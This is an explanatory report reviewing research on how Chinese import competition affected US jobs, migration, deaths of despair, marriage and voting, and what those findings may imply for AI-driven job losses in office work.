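Published estimates of the jobs lost to Chinese imports range from about 550,000 to 2.4 million. Much of the difference is because the estimates count different jobs over different years.

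The lowest figure, from *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019), is for manufacturing alone from 2000 to 2007. The paper attributes 16% of the decline in manufacturing jobs to China, using a model of the whole economy in which workers can move between states and industries at a cost. Such totals are sensitive to how economists build the model. For example, a 2015 draft by the same economists, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics*, put the loss at about 1 million jobs. The model also relies on people moving between regions over the long run, but the 2025 study finds that they seldom did so in response to this shock.

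Autor and colleagues (2013) estimate that import competition eliminated 548,000 manufacturing jobs in the 1990s and another 982,000 from 2000 to 2007, or 1.53 million in all. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) gives the highest estimate, 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs lost from 1999 to 2011. That estimate includes jobs outside manufacturing, such as jobs at the factories' suppliers.

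Some accounts mix job-loss figures from different periods. Equitable Growth (2025), a think tank, attributes about a quarter of the manufacturing decline between 2000 and 2007 to China and puts the loss over the same period at 1.5 to 2 million jobs. In the 2013 study, a quarter of that decline is 982,000 jobs, and the total of 1.53 million counts losses since 1990.

The share of the decline that researchers attribute to China varies just as widely, from 16% in the model by Caliendo and colleagues to 59.3% in the 2021 study. The arithmetic in the 2013 and 2021 studies shows that they agree closely, even though the 2013 study put the share at "one quarter".

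In the 2013 study, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowers manufacturing employment by 0.596 points of the working-age population. These imports rose by $1,839 per worker from 2000 to 2007, so the predicted fall is 1.839 × 0.596, or 1.10 points. That is 55% of the actual fall of 2.00 points. Autor and colleagues estimate that only 48% of the variation in import growth came from changes in China, and that American demand explains the rest. Counting only the part due to China reduces the share to 26%.

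Autor and colleagues skip that last step in their 2021 study. They multiply an effect of 1.79 points by the average rise in import penetration of 0.89 to get a fall of 1.59 points. This is 59.3% of the 2.68-point fall in manufacturing employment between 2001 and 2019. The same method gives 50.9% with household survey data, and the paper's summary uses the midpoint of 55%. Multiplying 59.3% by the earlier 48% would give about 28%, close to the earlier "one quarter".

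The lower share is the better estimate of the factory job losses caused by China's own rise. The higher share assumes that imports drawn in by American demand eliminate as many jobs as imports driven by Chinese productivity. That is doubtful, because rising demand also benefits American producers.

Both shares also depend on turning a relative effect into a national total, which requires assuming that a place with no exposure would have neither gained nor lost manufacturing jobs because of China. Comparisons between places cannot test this assumption. Autor and colleagues defended it in 2013 by pointing to the American trade deficit, since exports were not growing enough to create many factory jobs elsewhere.

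### Countries that sold more to China

Germany's imports from China also rose sharply, but it lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States. Its exports of machine tools and cars to China grew alongside its imports of labor-intensive goods. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that job growth in German export regions counteracted job losses in import-exposed ones. In the United States, manufacturing imports from China rose by $292 billion between 2000 and 2012, about four times the rise in exports to China.

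Exports made a similar difference elsewhere. Autor and colleagues report that losses were limited in Switzerland, which also sold much more to China, and particularly large in the United Kingdom, which did not. In Japan, places that specialized in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs. Many of those imports were parts and materials that made Japanese manufacturers more competitive, and Japan's exports were growing too.

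Using French data, Aghion and co-authors, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that employment fell at firms when China exported goods like the ones they sold, but not when it exported goods like the ones they bought as inputs.

This gives some support to Autor's view that AI will differ from the China shock because most firms will buy AI as an input. But the comparison with imported inputs is limited, because a cheap Chinese component replaces one from another supplier, whereas AI may replace the firm's own employees.

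National gains did not protect everyone. Germany avoided much of the national job loss, but its workers in import-competing industries still had slower earnings growth than comparable workers in other industries. The same was true in the United States, Finland and the United Kingdom.

### If AI followed the same pattern

A city that lost thousands of office jobs to AI might have more jobs than ever 15 or 20 years later. Its displaced workers could still be earning less than before, and people who were children when the layoffs began could hold most of the new jobs. Forecasts of regional recovery therefore need to specify whether recovery refers to the number of jobs, the employment rate or the earnings of the people who lost work.

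Places that lose jobs to AI might not recover as places exposed to Chinese imports did. Those places started to gain jobs overall only after Chinese import growth had leveled off. The growth came in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, where imports could not replace workers. AI can already do some of the office work in hospitals and schools, and it may keep improving for much longer than Chinese exports surged.

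College graduates accounted for more than nine-tenths of the net job growth in trade-exposed places by 2019. They are also the group most exposed to AI, so an AI shock could reduce demand for the workers who led the recovery from the trade shock.

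## Why few displaced workers moved away

Standard models of regional economies predict that people will leave a place after it loses jobs. In these models, lower pay and fewer openings lead some residents to move away and discourage outsiders from moving in. As the population shrinks, those who remain face less competition for work, and housing gets cheaper. People stop leaving once they would do no better in another region, and by then the employment rate is back to normal, even if the lost jobs never return.

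For people moving away to restore a place's employment rate, the working-age population has to fall by more than the number of lost jobs. If a place with 100 working-age residents, 75 of whom work, loses three jobs, its employment rate drops to 72%. Its working-age population must then fall by four to bring the rate back to 75%.

Places exposed to Chinese imports had not adjusted in this way by 2019, though they may still do so. Autor and colleagues point out that many Midwestern and Northeastern cities that lost industry after 1960 shrank a good deal relative to other cities, but often only decades after their decline began.

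### Fewer departures and fewer arrivals

*Places versus people* provides the best evidence on individual moves. It finds that by 2019, each standard deviation of exposure had lowered the share of incumbent manufacturing workers employed in another commuting zone by 1.63 percentage points. The 95% range is about 0.4 to 2.9 points, so it is fairly clear that exposure reduced moves, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

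Arrivals also fell. The table shows the estimated change in moves by 2019 for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, as a percentage of the working-age population in 2000.

| Workers | Leaving for a job in another zone | Arriving from a job in another zone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| Without a college degree | −0.76 | −1.08 |
| College graduates | +0.46 | +0.51 |
| Born in the United States | −0.65 | −0.78 |
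| Born abroad | +0.35 | +0.21 |

More college graduates left, as the models predict, but slightly more also arrived, so exposed places did not lose graduates through these moves. Departures from jobs in the bottom third of earnings fell by 0.63 points, while departures from top-third jobs rose by 0.49. White workers account for the entire fall in departures, since Black, Hispanic and other workers became more likely to leave.

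The fall in departures is less certain than it looks. About half of it comes from people outside manufacturing, for whom the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The records also begin in 2000, so they can't show whether fewer people left each place after that year than before it. If residents of furniture and textile towns were already less inclined to move, part of the gap in departures would have appeared without any imports. Consistent with this, the gap opened within two years, before most of the import growth.

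A move also appears in the records only if the person had a job in the new place. Someone who lost a factory job, moved in with relatives in another state and found no work there would be recorded as jobless, not as a mover.

Monras, in *Economic Shocks and Internal Migration*, also finds that internal migration responds to local shocks mostly through changes in how many people arrive. Fewer arrivals can bring a local labor market back into balance without helping displaced workers get jobs elsewhere. Monras estimates that about 60% of the initial differences between metropolitan areas after the Great Recession could fade within ten years.

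Migration responds strongly when a region's demand for workers rises. Foschi et al. (2025) find that unemployed residents fill most of the new jobs at first, but that after five years population growth accounts for roughly 60% of the employment gain. People aged 20 to 35 respond most. This fits the trade evidence if Americans readily move to growing places but seldom leave declining ones.

Foschi et al. also find no weakening of the migration response since the 1950s. This may not be reassuring for an AI forecast, because their measure could miss a decline, as Kovak (2025) explains in a discussion of their paper. Foschi et al. measure the share of an employment change that comes from migration. If Americans had become slower both to move and to take up local jobs, that share could stay the same while migration weakened.

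### Whether exposed places lost population

Studies disagree about whether exposed places grew or shrank relative to others. *Places versus people* finds that the population aged 18 to 24 fell by 1% to 2% per standard deviation of exposure in the first five or six years. It had recovered by 2010 and was 2% to 4% higher by 2019. The number of people aged 25 to 39 ended up almost unchanged, while the number aged 40 to 64 grew strongly.

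*Trading Places* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) cites other studies, including Greenland, Lopresti and McHenry (2019), that found a modest decline in the working-age population, mostly among the young. Greenland and his co-authors also suggested that the result depends on whether researchers account for how fast each place was growing before the shock. The 2021 study by Autor and colleagues found net departures only among immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39.

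*Trading Places* follows population by birthplace and education up to 2018. It compares a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th:

- The working-age population with no college education grew 1.9 percentage points less per decade in the more exposed zone. This difference was not statistically clear in 2007 but was by 2012.
- The immigrant population grew 2.8 points less per decade.
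- The US-born population grew 0.6 points less, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Immigrants' greater willingness to move did little to help exposed places, because few immigrants lived there. They made up 8.5% of working-age residents in the more exposed zone and 14.1% in the less exposed one. Most manufacturing had left the big northern cities for smaller towns by 1980, before immigration from Latin America peaked, and new immigrants tended to settle near earlier ones. Autor and colleagues calculate that changes in the immigrant population provided only 17.5% of the population adjustment the more exposed zone needed to keep its employment rate level with that of the less exposed zone.

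Both 2025 studies find that immigrants were more mobile than people born in the United States, but their results for the totals differ. *Places versus people* finds that exposure raised both the working-age population and the number of immigrants with jobs. *Trading Places* finds that the total population was flat or slightly lower and that there were fewer immigrants.

The studies use different population data and control for different local characteristics, which probably explains much of the conflict between their results. In *Places versus people*, controlling for population growth between 1970 and 1990 cuts the estimated rise in the working-age population from 5% to 3%. Kovak lists China shock research among several fields where places were already on different population paths before the shock. The evidence is too mixed to establish whether exposed places grew or shrank, but none of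 it shows an exodus large enough to restore their employment rates.

### Why people stayed

Family and friends are an obvious reason to stay. People in manufacturing regions are especially likely to live in the state where they were born, which Autor and colleagues suggest may mean they are unlikely to move. Parents who rely on a grandparent for childcare would struggle to replace that help in a new city, especially after losing a paycheck.

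Such ties have also grown stronger in places that grew quickly during the twentieth century, where most residents had once been newcomers. Coate and Mangum (2019), in *Fast Locations and Slowing Labor Mobility*, estimate that this stronger attachment to home explains most of the decline in American migration that population aging does not. The regions most exposed to Chinese imports were not growing faster than the country as a whole, so this trend probably matters less for them than for the cities that AI might affect.

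Local ties can explain why few people move in general, but not why exposure to imports would reduce departures further, unless residents of exposed places had stronger ties to begin with.

Housing costs could explain some of that reduction. House prices fell in exposed places, which made staying cheaper for renters. Owners who wanted to leave got less for their homes, while housing in growing cities was no cheaper. Albert and Monras (2020), in *Why Immigration is Different from Import Competition*, use housing to explain why import competition did lasting damage but large waves of immigration did not. Immigrants tend to arrive in expensive cities. Housing takes up a larger share of a small income, so a fall in pay gives people in those cities a strong reason to leave. Import competition also affected cheap places, where a fall in pay gave people less reason to leave.

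Government benefits work in a similar way. A Social Security check is the same size wherever the recipient lives, so it buys more where housing is cheap. In the 2021 study, Autor and colleagues found that the extra government money in exposed places came mostly through Social Security and Medicare and replaced very little of the lost income. Benefits may have encouraged older workers to stay, but they do little to explain why a 35-year-old would stay.

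People also stay when the places they might move to are also losing jobs. A furniture worker in Hickory would tend to look for work in other furniture towns, but Chinese imports were eliminating jobs there too. Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, argue that most conclusions from the usual statistical method are misleading because it relates a place's population to its own job losses and ignores losses in the places its residents might move to. If both places suffer equally, hardly anyone moves, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that workers are unwilling to move.

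*Trading Places* tests this by adding a measure of how exposed the likely destinations were for people leaving each zone. When the study treats places with a similar mix of immigrant groups as likely destinations, people were less likely to leave if those places were exposed too. When it uses distance instead, the estimate is too imprecise to be informative. In both versions, the estimated effect of a zone's own exposure barely changes. Poor prospects elsewhere may have kept some people in place, but this test gives no sign that those prospects were masking a strong tendency to leave exposed zones.

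Autor and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. One clue is that graduates were more likely than other workers to leave. This may be because they have more savings and wider contacts, or because employers elsewhere wanted graduates while the factories that hired people without degrees were closing in many places at once.

### Moving after an AI shock

If graduates moved because of their savings and contacts, they should cope with an AI shock better than factory workers coped with imports. But if they moved because other regions were hiring graduates, AI could remove that advantage by reducing such hiring.

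If AI eliminated many office jobs in a few cities while employers elsewhere were still hiring for similar work, graduates would probably leave in larger numbers than factory workers did, with younger graduates leaving first. High rents would add to the pressure to leave a city like San Jose, if Albert and Monras are right. Growing attachment to home would discourage people from leaving cities that expanded quickly in the last century. Migration may also depend on how widely job losses spread within a city. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) finds that industrial robots reduced local population while Chinese imports did not, because only robots reduced employment outside manufacturing.

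Moving would help workers much less in a nationwide shock. According to the Economic Innovation Group, moving from one of the ten most exposed commuting zones to an average one would have reduced a worker's exposure to Chinese imports by 83%, but a similar move would reduce AI exposure by only 17%. An accountant who moved from San Jose to Columbus might find employers there using the same software.

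This weakens Ozimek's argument that educated workers have better second and third options. In past downturns, some of those options were in other regions. If AI reduces demand for the same skills everywhere, graduates would have to change occupations, and willingness to move would not help much with that. Low migration after such a shock would not prove that graduates had become less mobile, because they would have little reason to move.

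Cities that depend on a steady supply of young graduates could shrink even if few displaced workers leave. If AI shocks resemble the local shocks that Monras studied, the first sign would be fewer people arriving rather than more people leaving. The trade-exposed places kept attracting graduates, who filled most of the new jobs, but a city that lost office work to AI might not attract them.

The Census Bureau already has the main data needed to tell which force is stronger. Its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program, which supplied the payroll records in *Places versus people*, links workers to employers over time. Researchers could combine it with survey data on occupations, follow people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI, and check after two, five and ten years how many worked in another zone and what they earned. They would also need to know whether employers in likely destinations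 were hiring for the same occupations. If displaced graduates leave only when such jobs are growing elsewhere, their mobility after the China shock is weak evidence of how many would move after a nationwide AI shock. If they leave at similar rates either way and recover their earnings, education itself is probably the advantage.

To improve on the trade research, researchers should measure how often people in each city moved before AI began to affect jobs, so that they do not mistake an old difference between cities for a new one. They should also use workers' home addresses. *Places versus people* assigns workers to their employer's location, which works well for factories, but an office worker who takes a remote job with a distant company could appear to have moved while still living in the same home.

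## Deaths, drug use and family life after trade shocks

In the American counties most exposed to Chinese imports, overdose deaths rose, fewer young adults married, and more children grew up poor. Job loss alone cannot explain the deaths, because death rates usually fall in recessions, when many people lose work. Predicting whether office workers who lose jobs to AI would face similar harms therefore requires knowing why losing factory jobs was so dangerous, which researchers only partly understand.

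Much of the research concerns deaths of despair, meaning deaths from drug overdose, suicide and alcohol-related liver disease. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton drew attention in 2015 to the rise in these deaths among middle-aged white Americans. They blame disadvantages that build up over a lifetime, beginning with poor job prospects for people without a college degree. Researchers can use the China shock to test this explanation.

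### More overdoses where exposure was greater

Pierce and Schott used all U.S. death certificates from 1990 to 2013 to calculate age-adjusted death rates in about 3,100 counties. They then checked whether death rates in counties whose industries had wide tariff gaps diverged from those in other counties after Congress passed PNTR in October 2000.

Moving a county from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to import competition raised overdose deaths by 2 to 3 per 100,000 residents a year, compared with an average rate of 5 in 2000. In a county of 100,000 people, that adds up to roughly 25 to 40 extra deaths by 2013. Overdose deaths had not been rising faster in the more exposed counties during the 1990s.

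The increase in deaths appears only among white residents. It was somewhat sharper for men than for women and covered most age groups from 20 to 54. Those are prime working ages, and unemployment in the same counties rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, which suggests the deaths were related to work.

The racial pattern is harder to explain by factory employment, because white people held 84% of manufacturing jobs and made up 82% of the population. Pierce and Schott suggest that white workers held more of the best-paid factory jobs and so had more to lose. They also note that other groups live in fewer counties, which makes estimates for them less precise.

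### How the suicide finding faded

Suicide was the main result in Pierce and Schott's 2016 draft. In that draft, the same increase in exposure raised suicides by 4.0% (0.42 per 100,000) and accidental poisonings, which include drug overdoses, by 27.7% (about 1.3 per 100,000). By 2018 their estimate for overdoses had grown, and they could no longer distinguish the effect on suicide from zero. They also emphasized overdoses in the version published in 2020.

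Two changes in method probably account for much of the difference. The later analysis allows for counties in the same state having good and bad years together, which widens the margin of error, so a 4% effect could easily be indistinguishable from zero. It also holds constant each county's share of jobs in manufacturing. Deaths of despair rose in manufacturing counties throughout the period, including before PNTR, so the draft's estimate of the law's effect may include part of an older trend. The new control could also remove some of the law's real effect from the estimate, because manufacturing counties and exposed counties are largely the same places.

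The evidence on suicide is therefore fragile. The overdose finding holds under both changes, but it became less certain when Pierce and Schott compared only counties in the same state and year. The 2016 estimate for poisonings shrank and lost statistical significance among white men and women. The 2018 estimate for overdoses became very imprecise, though it was still positive. This comparison removes differences in state drug policy but also much of the variation in exposure, so an unclear result doesn't show that trade had no effect.

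### When a car plant closed

Tariff gaps are an indirect measure of what happened to a town. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019) studied a more visible event, the closure of a car assembly plant, in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*. They compared 112 counties that relied heavily on manufacturing, all in commuting zones with at least one car assembly plant in 1999. A plant in the commuting zone closed between 2002 and 2009 for 29 of the counties, while the local plants stayed open through 2016 for the other 83.

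Before the closures, opioid overdoses killed about 1 in 100,000 working-age adults a year in both groups of counties. Five years after a closure, the rate was 8.6 deaths per 100,000 higher (95% range 2.6 to 14.6) than if the county had followed the trend in the other group. The gap widened each year for five years and then leveled off.

The study also describes the effect as an 85% increase. The article's text compares this with a rate of 12 per 100,000 in counties without closures, but 8.6 is 72% of 12. The corrected abstract (2020) instead compares the increase with the rate that the closure counties would have had without a closure, which works out at about 10. The absolute increase of 8.6 per 100,000 is clearer because it does not depend on the choice of baseline.

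Deaths rose most among white men aged 18 to 34, by 20.1 per 100,000, compared with 12.8 for white men aged 35 to 65. Many of the younger men would have been too young to have had a long career at the plant. Their deaths fit the finding that much of the decline in factory work came from employers hiring fewer young people. But the researchers could not tell from death certificates who had worked at a plant or hoped to.

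Only ten commuting zones had a plant closure, so a local surge in drug dealing in a few of them could distort the estimate. In counties that relied less on manufacturing, Venkataramani and colleagues found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The result may apply only where a plant dominates local working life. If Autor is right that AI will change jobs without putting whole industries out of business, few towns that depend on office work will experience a shock as abrupt as a plant closure.

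### Drug supply as a rival explanation

Opioids became much easier to get in the same years. Cerdá, Krawczyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, report that American doctors prescribed 96 milligrams of opioids per person in 1997 and more than 700 in 2007. The drug company Purdue Pharma had introduced the painkiller OxyContin in the mid-1990s and marketed it as nonaddictive. The price of a gram of pure heroin fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. From 2013, dealers often mixed heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid 30 to 40 times as strong.

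The economist Christopher Ruhm argues that drug availability explains more of the variation in overdose deaths than economic conditions do. If pills reached factory regions first for reasons unrelated to jobs, trade researchers would wrongly attribute the deaths to imports. Pierce and Schott tested this by accounting for how many kinds of opioid law each state had passed, and their estimate barely changed. But those laws date from 2006 to 2012, while the gap in overdose deaths opened soon after 2000, so the laws are a poor guide to how many pills had already reached a county.

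It is more plausible that job loss and drug supply worked together. Disability payments rose in exposed counties, and applying for them may have brought laid-off workers into contact with doctors who prescribed opioids. Cerdá and colleagues report that nearly half of disabled adults in Medicare data from 2007 to 2011 had filled at least one opioid prescription, and almost a quarter had filled six or more. Pierce and Schott had no prescription records, so they could not confirm that displaced workers got opioids this way.

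The interaction could also explain the racial pattern. Doctors are less likely to give opioids to Black patients than to white patients with the same condition and level of pain. Black workers who lost factory jobs may have been just as distressed but had less access to the opioids that killed some of their white coworkers.

On this account, the extra 2 to 3 deaths per 100,000 are specific to their period. Similar layoffs would probably have caused fewer overdoses before OxyContin, and they might cause more where fentanyl is common.

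### Why trade shocks kill and recessions do not

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) helps separate the effects of trade from those of opioids, because it took effect in January 1994, before OxyContin went on sale. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) ranked commuting zones by how many of their workers made goods that American tariffs had protected and that Mexico was strong in exporting. They compared zones with similar manufacturing shares in the same part of the country.

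In the 15 years after NAFTA, average exposure to Mexican competition raised a zone's yearly death rate by 0.68%, with a 95% range of about 0.3% to 1.1%. The rise was largest among working-age men, but death rates also rose among women and older people. Smoking increased and people reported worse health. *Trading Goods for Lives* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, adds that drug deaths and suicides rose, so the evidence on suicide now differs between NAFTA and PNTR.

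Deaths from most major causes increased, so the harm cannot have come only through opioids. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that when either NAFTA or Chinese imports lower the employment rate by one percentage point, total mortality rises by about 1.5%. At the national death rate in 2000, that is about 13 more deaths a year per 100,000 people, several times the increase in overdoses. In 2018, Pierce and Schott found no link between PNTR and any of 16 broad categories of disease, which seems to conflict with the increase across most causes. Both findings could be right if a rise of 1% or 2% in deaths from each disease was too small to detect separately but showed up in the total.

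When a recession causes the same one-point fall in employment, mortality drops by about 0.5%. Ruhm found in 2000 that rising unemployment goes with fewer deaths from heart disease and car accidents, though with more suicides. Pierce and Schott reported a similar result for trade in a 2016 draft, with fatal heart attacks falling by 3.8% in more exposed counties. That is about 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000, more than the draft's combined increase in suicides and poisonings. But total deaths from internal causes, such as cancer and heart disease, rose by 1.7%. Pierce and Schott suggest that fatal heart attacks fell because fewer people were doing physically strenuous factory work. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI would not get this benefit, because their work was not physically strenuous.

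To find out why recessions and trade shocks affect mortality differently, Finkelstein and colleagues looked at which jobs disappeared. Trade shocks eliminate mostly manufacturing jobs, while recessions also eliminate many others. In the Great Recession, the mix of lost jobs varied from place to place. Mortality rose where manufacturing employment fell and declined where other employment fell. They estimate that a recession with the same mix of job losses as a trade shock would have been about as deadly as the trade shock.

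This comparison is weak evidence of how a permanent fall in demand for office work would affect deaths. Taken literally, it implies that AI layoffs would reduce deaths, because office jobs are not in manufacturing. But non-manufacturing workers include waiters, builders and shop assistants as well as analysts, and many people who lose such jobs in a recession find similar ones when it ends. Places that lost factory jobs in the Great Recession also tended to face Chinese competition, so the extra deaths there may partly reflect the trade shock.

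BFI gives two possible reasons why manufacturing is different, both of which the researchers consider speculative:

1. Manufacturing employs many men of prime working age, and the danger may come from those men losing work, whatever the industry.
2. Factory jobs tend to be well paid and unionized, and people hold them for a long time, so displaced workers struggle to find anything comparable.

If the first reason is correct, an AI shock to clerical work, where most employees are women, would be less deadly than factory closings. The second reason implies that office workers who have spent decades building a career and cannot find a similar job would also be at risk.

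### Men's jobs, women's jobs and marriage

Some industries that faced Chinese competition employed mostly men and others mostly women, so researchers can study the first reason more closely. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) split each commuting zone's trade exposure by men's and women's shares of the jobs in each affected industry. If men held 70% of the jobs in a local industry, 70% of its exposure counted as a shock to men's jobs and 30% as a shock to women's.

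The table shows the estimated effect of one additional point of import penetration per decade between 1990 and the mid-2010s, which is close to the average increase. It covers adults in their late teens to thirties and children under 18.

| Outcome | Shock to all jobs | Shock to men's jobs | Shock to women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male deaths minus female deaths, per 100,000 of each sex over ten years | +64 | +190 | −77 |
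| Women who are married | −1.0 points | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Births per 1,000 women a year | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | +0.5 points | +3.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Children in poverty | +0.6 points | +2.1 points | −1.1 points |

The effects of shocks to women's jobs on deaths and child poverty are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The figures in the middle column are larger than what a typical place experienced. Men held about 60% of the exposed jobs, so the exposure of men's jobs rose by well under one point per decade on average.

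Poisoning by drugs or alcohol accounted for 19.5 of the 64 extra male deaths. HIV, which often spreads through drug injection, accounted for 21.6, and homicide for another 14.0, though that estimate is less certain. Suicide did not contribute. Because the study measures the gap between men and women, it would miss any cause of death that rose equally for both.

Men and women lost manufacturing jobs at about the same rate, but men also lost work in other industries, so their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for women. Among people aged 18 to 25, most of the women who were no longer working had enrolled in school, while most of the men who were no longer working were not studying.

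Autor and colleagues relate the marriage results to two older theories. The economist Gary Becker argued that couples gain more from marriage when one partner earns much more than the other, because one can then specialize in paid work and the other in the home. That gain shrinks when men's pay falls and grows when women's pay falls. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that when blue-collar work disappears, a neighborhood runs short of men with a secure income, and women have less reason to marry. Shocks to women's jobs had the effect Becker's theory predicts. The overall trade shock lowered men's earnings both in absolute terms and relative to women's, so its effect on marriage can't be used to tell which of the two declines matters more.

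Births fell, but by less than marriage did, so a larger share of mothers were unmarried and more children lived with a single parent. In 1990, 47% of children living with a single parent who had no partner in the household were poor, compared with 9% of children in married households.

Scaled up to the whole country, the estimates imply that trade with China explains 1.6 percentage points of the 4.0-point rise in child poverty between 1990 and 2014, and 2.4 points of the 16.7-point fall in marriage among young women. These totals are as uncertain as the national estimates of job losses, but even taken at face value, they imply that most of the decline in marriage had other causes.

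The harm to children may last much longer than any of these studies can observe. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *Early-life local labor market conditions and old-age male mortality*, traced men born in New England between 1900 and 1940, a period that included the collapse of the region's textile industry. They found no effect on lifespan among the men as a whole. But men born outside the cities after the decline began, in the counties that relied most on textiles, lived about 3.6 months less if their families had stayed. The loss was larger for sons of less-educated fathers. Families had little public help at the time, so the result may exaggerate the risk to children today, but it suggests that the harm can reach the next generation in places where few people move away.

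### Would office workers face the same dangers?

Pierce and Schott conclude that their results could help explain AI's effects if it causes "similarly sudden and geographically concentrated declines in employment". The Economic Innovation Group expects AI's effects to be spread much more evenly. Even a concentrated AI shock would lead to similar deaths only if whatever caused the deaths after the trade shock also applied to office workers.

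Lost income is the simplest explanation. Beseran, Pericàs and colleagues (2022), in *Deaths of Despair*, cite research that links a 10% rise in the minimum wage to 2.7% fewer suicides among less-educated adults, so even modest amounts of money may matter. But deaths do not rise in recessions, when incomes also fall, which suggests that the loss has to last. If income is the main cause, call-center staff and clerks with few savings would be in about as much danger as factory workers were. A manager with savings and an employed spouse would be safer for a year or two, but not if the next job permanently paid half as much.

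If the harm comes from lost status, the people most at risk would instead be specialists whose expertise AI makes less valuable, including some who quickly find other work. Beseran and colleagues report 2.9 deaths of despair per 100,000 among managers and professionals, compared with 9 among unemployed people and 19 among people outside the labor force. But those managers and professionals still have their jobs, so their low rate doesn't show that they would cope well without them.

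The harm could instead come from having too much empty time. Beseran and colleagues cite a study in which recent job loss was strongly linked to suicide, and leaving the labor force was strongly linked to drug poisoning. Cause and effect could run either way, since addiction also drives people out of work. If idleness causes the deaths, office workers who soon found any job, even a worse one, would be fairly safe. Those most at risk would be people who stopped looking for work and young people who never got a first job.

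Americans often lose health insurance along with their jobs, and office workers are especially likely to have coverage through an employer. If lost insurance caused the deaths, they should have come mainly from treatable diseases such as cancer and diabetes. The 2018 analysis of PNTR found no increase in deaths from such diseases, though the NAFTA study found more deaths from most major causes. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite evidence that men in Denmark and the Netherlands die at higher rates after plant closures and mass layoffs, even though both countries insure everyone. Losing insurance is unlikely to be the main cause. Americans who lose a job can now buy coverage under the Affordable Care Act, which was not available for most of the period the trade studies cover.

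The drug supply is the hardest of these conditions to predict. In the 2000s, some workers became addicted after they were injured in physical jobs, claimed disability and were prescribed opioids. Few accountants or programmers would become addicted this way. Doctors also prescribe opioids more cautiously now, but fentanyl makes illegal drugs far more lethal. Applying the overdose estimates from PNTR directly to AI would assume that displaced office workers would have the same access to the same drugs, which is unlikely.

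The results on marriage are even harder to apply to AI. If AI mainly displaced women from clerical work, the estimates for women's jobs would predict more marriages and more births. But those estimates come from a period when men usually earned much more than women. In 1990 the median young man earned $13,376 a year more than the median young woman, and the gap shrank by about $2,100 a decade after that. If the woman is the main earner, losing her job could strain a couple as much as losing a factory job once did.

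## Voting and political polarization

In the United States, places that faced more competition from Chinese imports became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress. In western Europe, such places voted more for nationalist and radical-right parties. The changes in vote share were small but large enough to matter in close races. The American estimates are less certain than the estimates of the effects on jobs. An AI shock might push voters in another direction, because many of the people losing work would be urban graduates, and they could blame a company instead of a foreign country.

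### Matching imports to elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured exposure with the same formula and instrument as the job studies, using import growth from 2002 to 2010. Because congressional districts often cut across commuting zones, they divided the mainland into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district. They gave each piece the exposure of its commuting zone and weighted the pieces so that all 432 districts counted equally.

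States also redraw districts after each census, and 425 of the 432 districts had new boundaries in 2012. New boundaries can change who wins even if no voter changes their mind. In years with redistricting, about 16% of redrawn districts switched parties, compared with 4% of the others. The researchers therefore left out any two-year period in which a district's boundaries changed.

The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

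| Outcome | Period | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters | 2002 to 2010 | +2.6 points | +0.7 to +4.4 |
| Donations from liberal donors | 2002 to 2010 | +35% | +5% to +65% |
| Donations from moderate donors | 2002 to 2010 | +12% | −7% to +30% |
| Donations from conservative donors | 2002 to 2010 | +23% | −4% to +49% |
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004 to 2012 | +5 points | 0 to +10 |
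| Republican share of the House vote | 2002 to 2010 | −0.5 points | −6.3 to +5.2 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002 to 2010 | +11.8 points | +0.2 to +23.4 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000 to 2016 | +1.0 points | 0 to +2.0 |

Most of these ranges include zero or nearly do. The clearest results are increases in turnout and in donations from liberal donors, neither of which is a shift to the right.

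A five-point gain in Fox News's share of the audience for the three big cable news channels, of which it is the most conservative, amounts to one or two in every thousand households with a television. At a typical moment on a weekday evening, only about 2.4% of these households were watching any of the three channels in November 2004, and 3.9% in 2016. The gain is better evidence that tastes were changing than that television changed many votes.

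### More Republican seats without more Republican votes

Exposure to import competition raised the chance that a district elected a Republican by about 12 percentage points but left the party's share of the vote roughly unchanged. A plausible explanation is that Republicans gained votes in close races and lost them where they had votes to spare. The estimates show gains in the 179 competitive districts and losses in the 124 that Republicans held safely, but neither is precise enough to confirm this.

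The gain in seats also came late. Exposure had little effect on which party won House seats in 2004, 2006 or 2008. The effect appeared in 2010, nine years after China joined the WTO, and lasted until at least 2016. In 2010 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, helped many new Republicans into Congress. Job losses may change who governs only when a party or movement is ready to make use of them.

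Conservatives made all of the Republican gains. Autor and colleagues judged each winner's ideology by their campaign donors, and counted Republicans as conservative if they were to the right of the party's 2002 median. By 2016, greater exposure had raised the chance of electing a conservative Republican by about 13 percentage points, though the estimate's range again includes zero. Moderate Democrats suffered most of the corresponding losses.

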